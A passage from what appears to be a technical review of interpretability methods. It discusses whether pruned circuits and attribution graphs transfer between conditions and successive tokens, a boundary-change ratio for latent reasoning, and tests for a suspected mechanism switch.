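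They also tried neighbouring ACDC thresholds for circuits from the mixed condition. From the loosest of three thresholds to the strictest, the circuits shrank two- to threefold, for example from 5,949 to 2,073 edges in one model. The share of accuracy that carried over to the other conditions stayed within 5.5 percentage points of its value at the middle threshold. This is good evidence that whole circuits transfer regardless of the exact cut-off, but they did not check the condition-specific edges separately.

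The added edges helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This difference nearly vanished when ablated activations were set to zero, but zeroing also reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, leaving little to measure there. A second set of 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, gave similar results, with 94–99% of the benefit carrying over in the matched comparison.

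For anyone comparing successive tokens, the study's main limitation is that it did not test specialisation by token position. ACDC kept or dropped each edge at all positions together, so the transfer test could have missed two bands using the same edge at different positions. An additional check found that bands differed slightly in where their shared edges mattered, by one or two percentage points of the edges' attribution, but it did not test whether position-specific circuits transfer. The study also did not test the features inside a component, which are the nodes of an attribution graph.

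### The same tests on a known change of rule

To check that the test can detect a real change of mechanism, the researchers built a case in which the rule did change. They trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token of the prompt acts as a cue. With one cue, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word. With the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and look up the last word in a table it memorised during training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different correct answers.

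Seven of the transformers learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on a group of attention heads and the memorised table depended on a group of MLP blocks. The researchers then ran the same circuit search and transfer tests on these six.

| Comparison | Average Jaccard overlap | Did the circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, new sample | 0.79 | Yes, with 99.9% of their accuracy |
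| Different rules | 0.21 | No, accuracy was 58% when guessing would give 50% |

The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect a different computation, at least in small models with two cleanly separated rules. A large model that mixes copying and recall would be a harder case.

Jaccard overlap alone would not have reliably distinguished the two experiments. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 here, while the two circuits that Chen and colleagues found for a single naming task overlapped by only 0.04. We therefore can't use a fixed overlap threshold to decide whether two circuits perform different computations.

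### Measuring how abrupt a change is

Transfer tests can show that a computation differs, but not how suddenly it changed. Huang and Qi (2026), in *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, measured this in models that do part of their reasoning without words. Such a model feeds its internal state back in as the next input for five steps, called continuous thoughts, before writing ordinary text.

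At each step, Huang and Qi converted the model's last internal state into probabilities for the next token, p_t. They measured the change from one step to the next with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, J_t = JS(p_t, p_t+1), which is zero for identical distributions. Finally, they divided the change at the boundary between thoughts and text by the median change within the same run:

R = J_boundary / (median J_within + 10⁻⁸)

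The tiny constant only prevents division by zero. An R of 1 means the change at the boundary was no larger than usual. In Llama-3.1-8B, R was between 15 and 24 on three tasks, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for a version of the model that reasoned in words. In Llama-2-7B, it was 5.6 to 7.3, compared with about 0.9. R can therefore detect a real jump, and it stays near 1 when a boundary is unremarkable.

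R measures the model's output probabilities, not its attribution graphs, so a high value doesn't show that the mechanism changed. It can also be high because the other changes were small. Training doesn't require continuous thoughts to correspond to words, so the word probabilities may hardly move from one thought to the next. With five thoughts, the median is also calculated from only four changes.

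Huang and Qi also found that a large internal change can have little effect on the output. They pushed the internal states of the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B by similar amounts, but word probabilities shifted only 1–5% as much in the version that reasoned without words as in the other. The size of an internal change is therefore a poor guide to its importance unless an intervention confirms that the change affects the output.

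### Testing a suspected switch between two tokens

Suppose an edge is present at token t and missing at token t+1, and a threshold sweep shows that the difference persists over a wide range of cut-offs. The researcher can first compute a version of R for graphs, which is the total variation between the unpruned graphs for these two tokens divided by the median for the other adjacent pairs in the answer. If the suspected pair differs by 0.30 and the median is 0.25, R is 1.2, and there is little sign of an abrupt change. If the median is 0.03, R is 10, and further tests are worthwhile.

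The next step is to ablate the missing edge at both tokens, including the one where it was pruned. A suitable measure is the difference in logit between the chosen token and a plausible alternative. If ablation lowers this difference by 0.30 at token t and 0.26 at t+1, the edge had nearly the same effect at both tokens and pruning hid it at t+1. If ablation lowers the difference by 0.30 at token t and has no effect at t+1, the edge probably did stop mattering.

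Ablating an edge that matters can have no effect if other parts of the model compensate. Kamath and colleagues suspect this happened in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, where later heads seemed to take over when the earlier ones stopped attending to the name. When they froze attention in the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Repeating an ablation with the other heads frozen can therefore reveal an edge whose loss those heads would otherwise make up for.

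The strongest test is to exchange the circuits. Let C_t be the circuit for token t, F(C, t) a measure of how well circuit C reproduces the behaviour at token t when the researcher ablates everything outside it, and F₀(t) the same measure with no circuit at all. Then

transfer(t → t+1) = (F(C_t, t+1) − F₀(t+1)) / (F(C_t+1, t+1) − F₀(t+1))

A value near 1 means the earlier circuit works about as well at t+1 as the circuit extracted there, and a value near 0 means the earlier circuit contributes almost nothing.

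The researcher should also run the later circuit at token t. In the largest model in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits for common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Both kinds of circuit followed the same rule, but the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. A failure in only one direction may reflect a difference in circuit size, so the researcher should repeat the test with circuits of equal size.

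The test should also keep only the edges in the circuit itself. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, even edges that the search rejected. In the Pythia experiments, this raised the accuracy of the common edges by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a circuit that had failed to transfer could easily pass such a test.

When comparing circuits for successive tokens, the researcher first has to match positions by role, because the circuit for token t has no nodes at the new last position. A transfer can also fail because the targets differ, so the researcher should either swap only the earlier parts of the circuits or compare tokens of the same kind.

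If a circuit fails to transfer, the model may still be doing the same computation by another route. The researcher can test this by swapping an intermediate result, such as the name that an attention head copied to the end of the text. If the output changes to match the inserted name at both tokens, the later steps use the two results in the same way, but the earlier steps could still have computed them by different rules. The table shows the expected results in clear cases.

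| Kind of change | Exchanging the circuits | Ablating the vanished edge |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation, reweighted | Both circuits work at both tokens | A similar effect at both tokens |
| Same computation, different route | Both work if both routes are available at both tokens | May matter at only one token |
| Different computation | At least one circuit fails, even at equal size | Often matters at only one token |
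| Different target only | Both work if the exchange leaves out target-specific features | A similar effect when measured on the same logit |

Cho and colleagues ran a rough version of a transfer test on features. They selected prompt features by their attribution to only the first or only the last token of an answer, scaled those features, and measured the effect on logits across the answer. The effects were smaller than when they selected features by attribution to the whole answer, but in the same direction. Some of the same prompt features therefore seem to influence the logits throughout the answer, even though the ranking of features changes considerably over its course.

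### Published claims of a switch

Eight searches of arXiv found no paper that uses pruned attribution graphs to claim that a model switches mechanism between successive tokens, and no re-analysis of such a claim with a different cut-off. The searches did not cover blogs, forums or news articles, which may contain examples.

The closest match in method is *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which compares pruned feature graphs for a model that writes to, reads from and manages a memory. At 14 billion parameters, the circuits for writing and managing had no overlap, which the paper describes as complete separation into two families. But the overlap at 4 billion parameters was already only 0.071, equivalent to two sets of 15 items sharing two, so a few items near the cut-off could account for the drop to zero. The paper also reports causal tests of its circuits, which are better evidence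 than the overlap. It compares different memory operations, so it makes no claim about successive tokens.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) examines a reasoning model that is about to write "Wait" and reconsider its answer, a point where a reader might well suspect a switch of mechanism. The paper graphs what training for reasoning added to that prediction. Part of the attribution comes directly from places earlier in the text where the model had backtracked, which suggests that it was partly copying an earlier pattern. A graph for "Wait" alone can't show that the token before it came from a different mechanism. That would require a graph for the earlier token too, and an intervention at both tokens.
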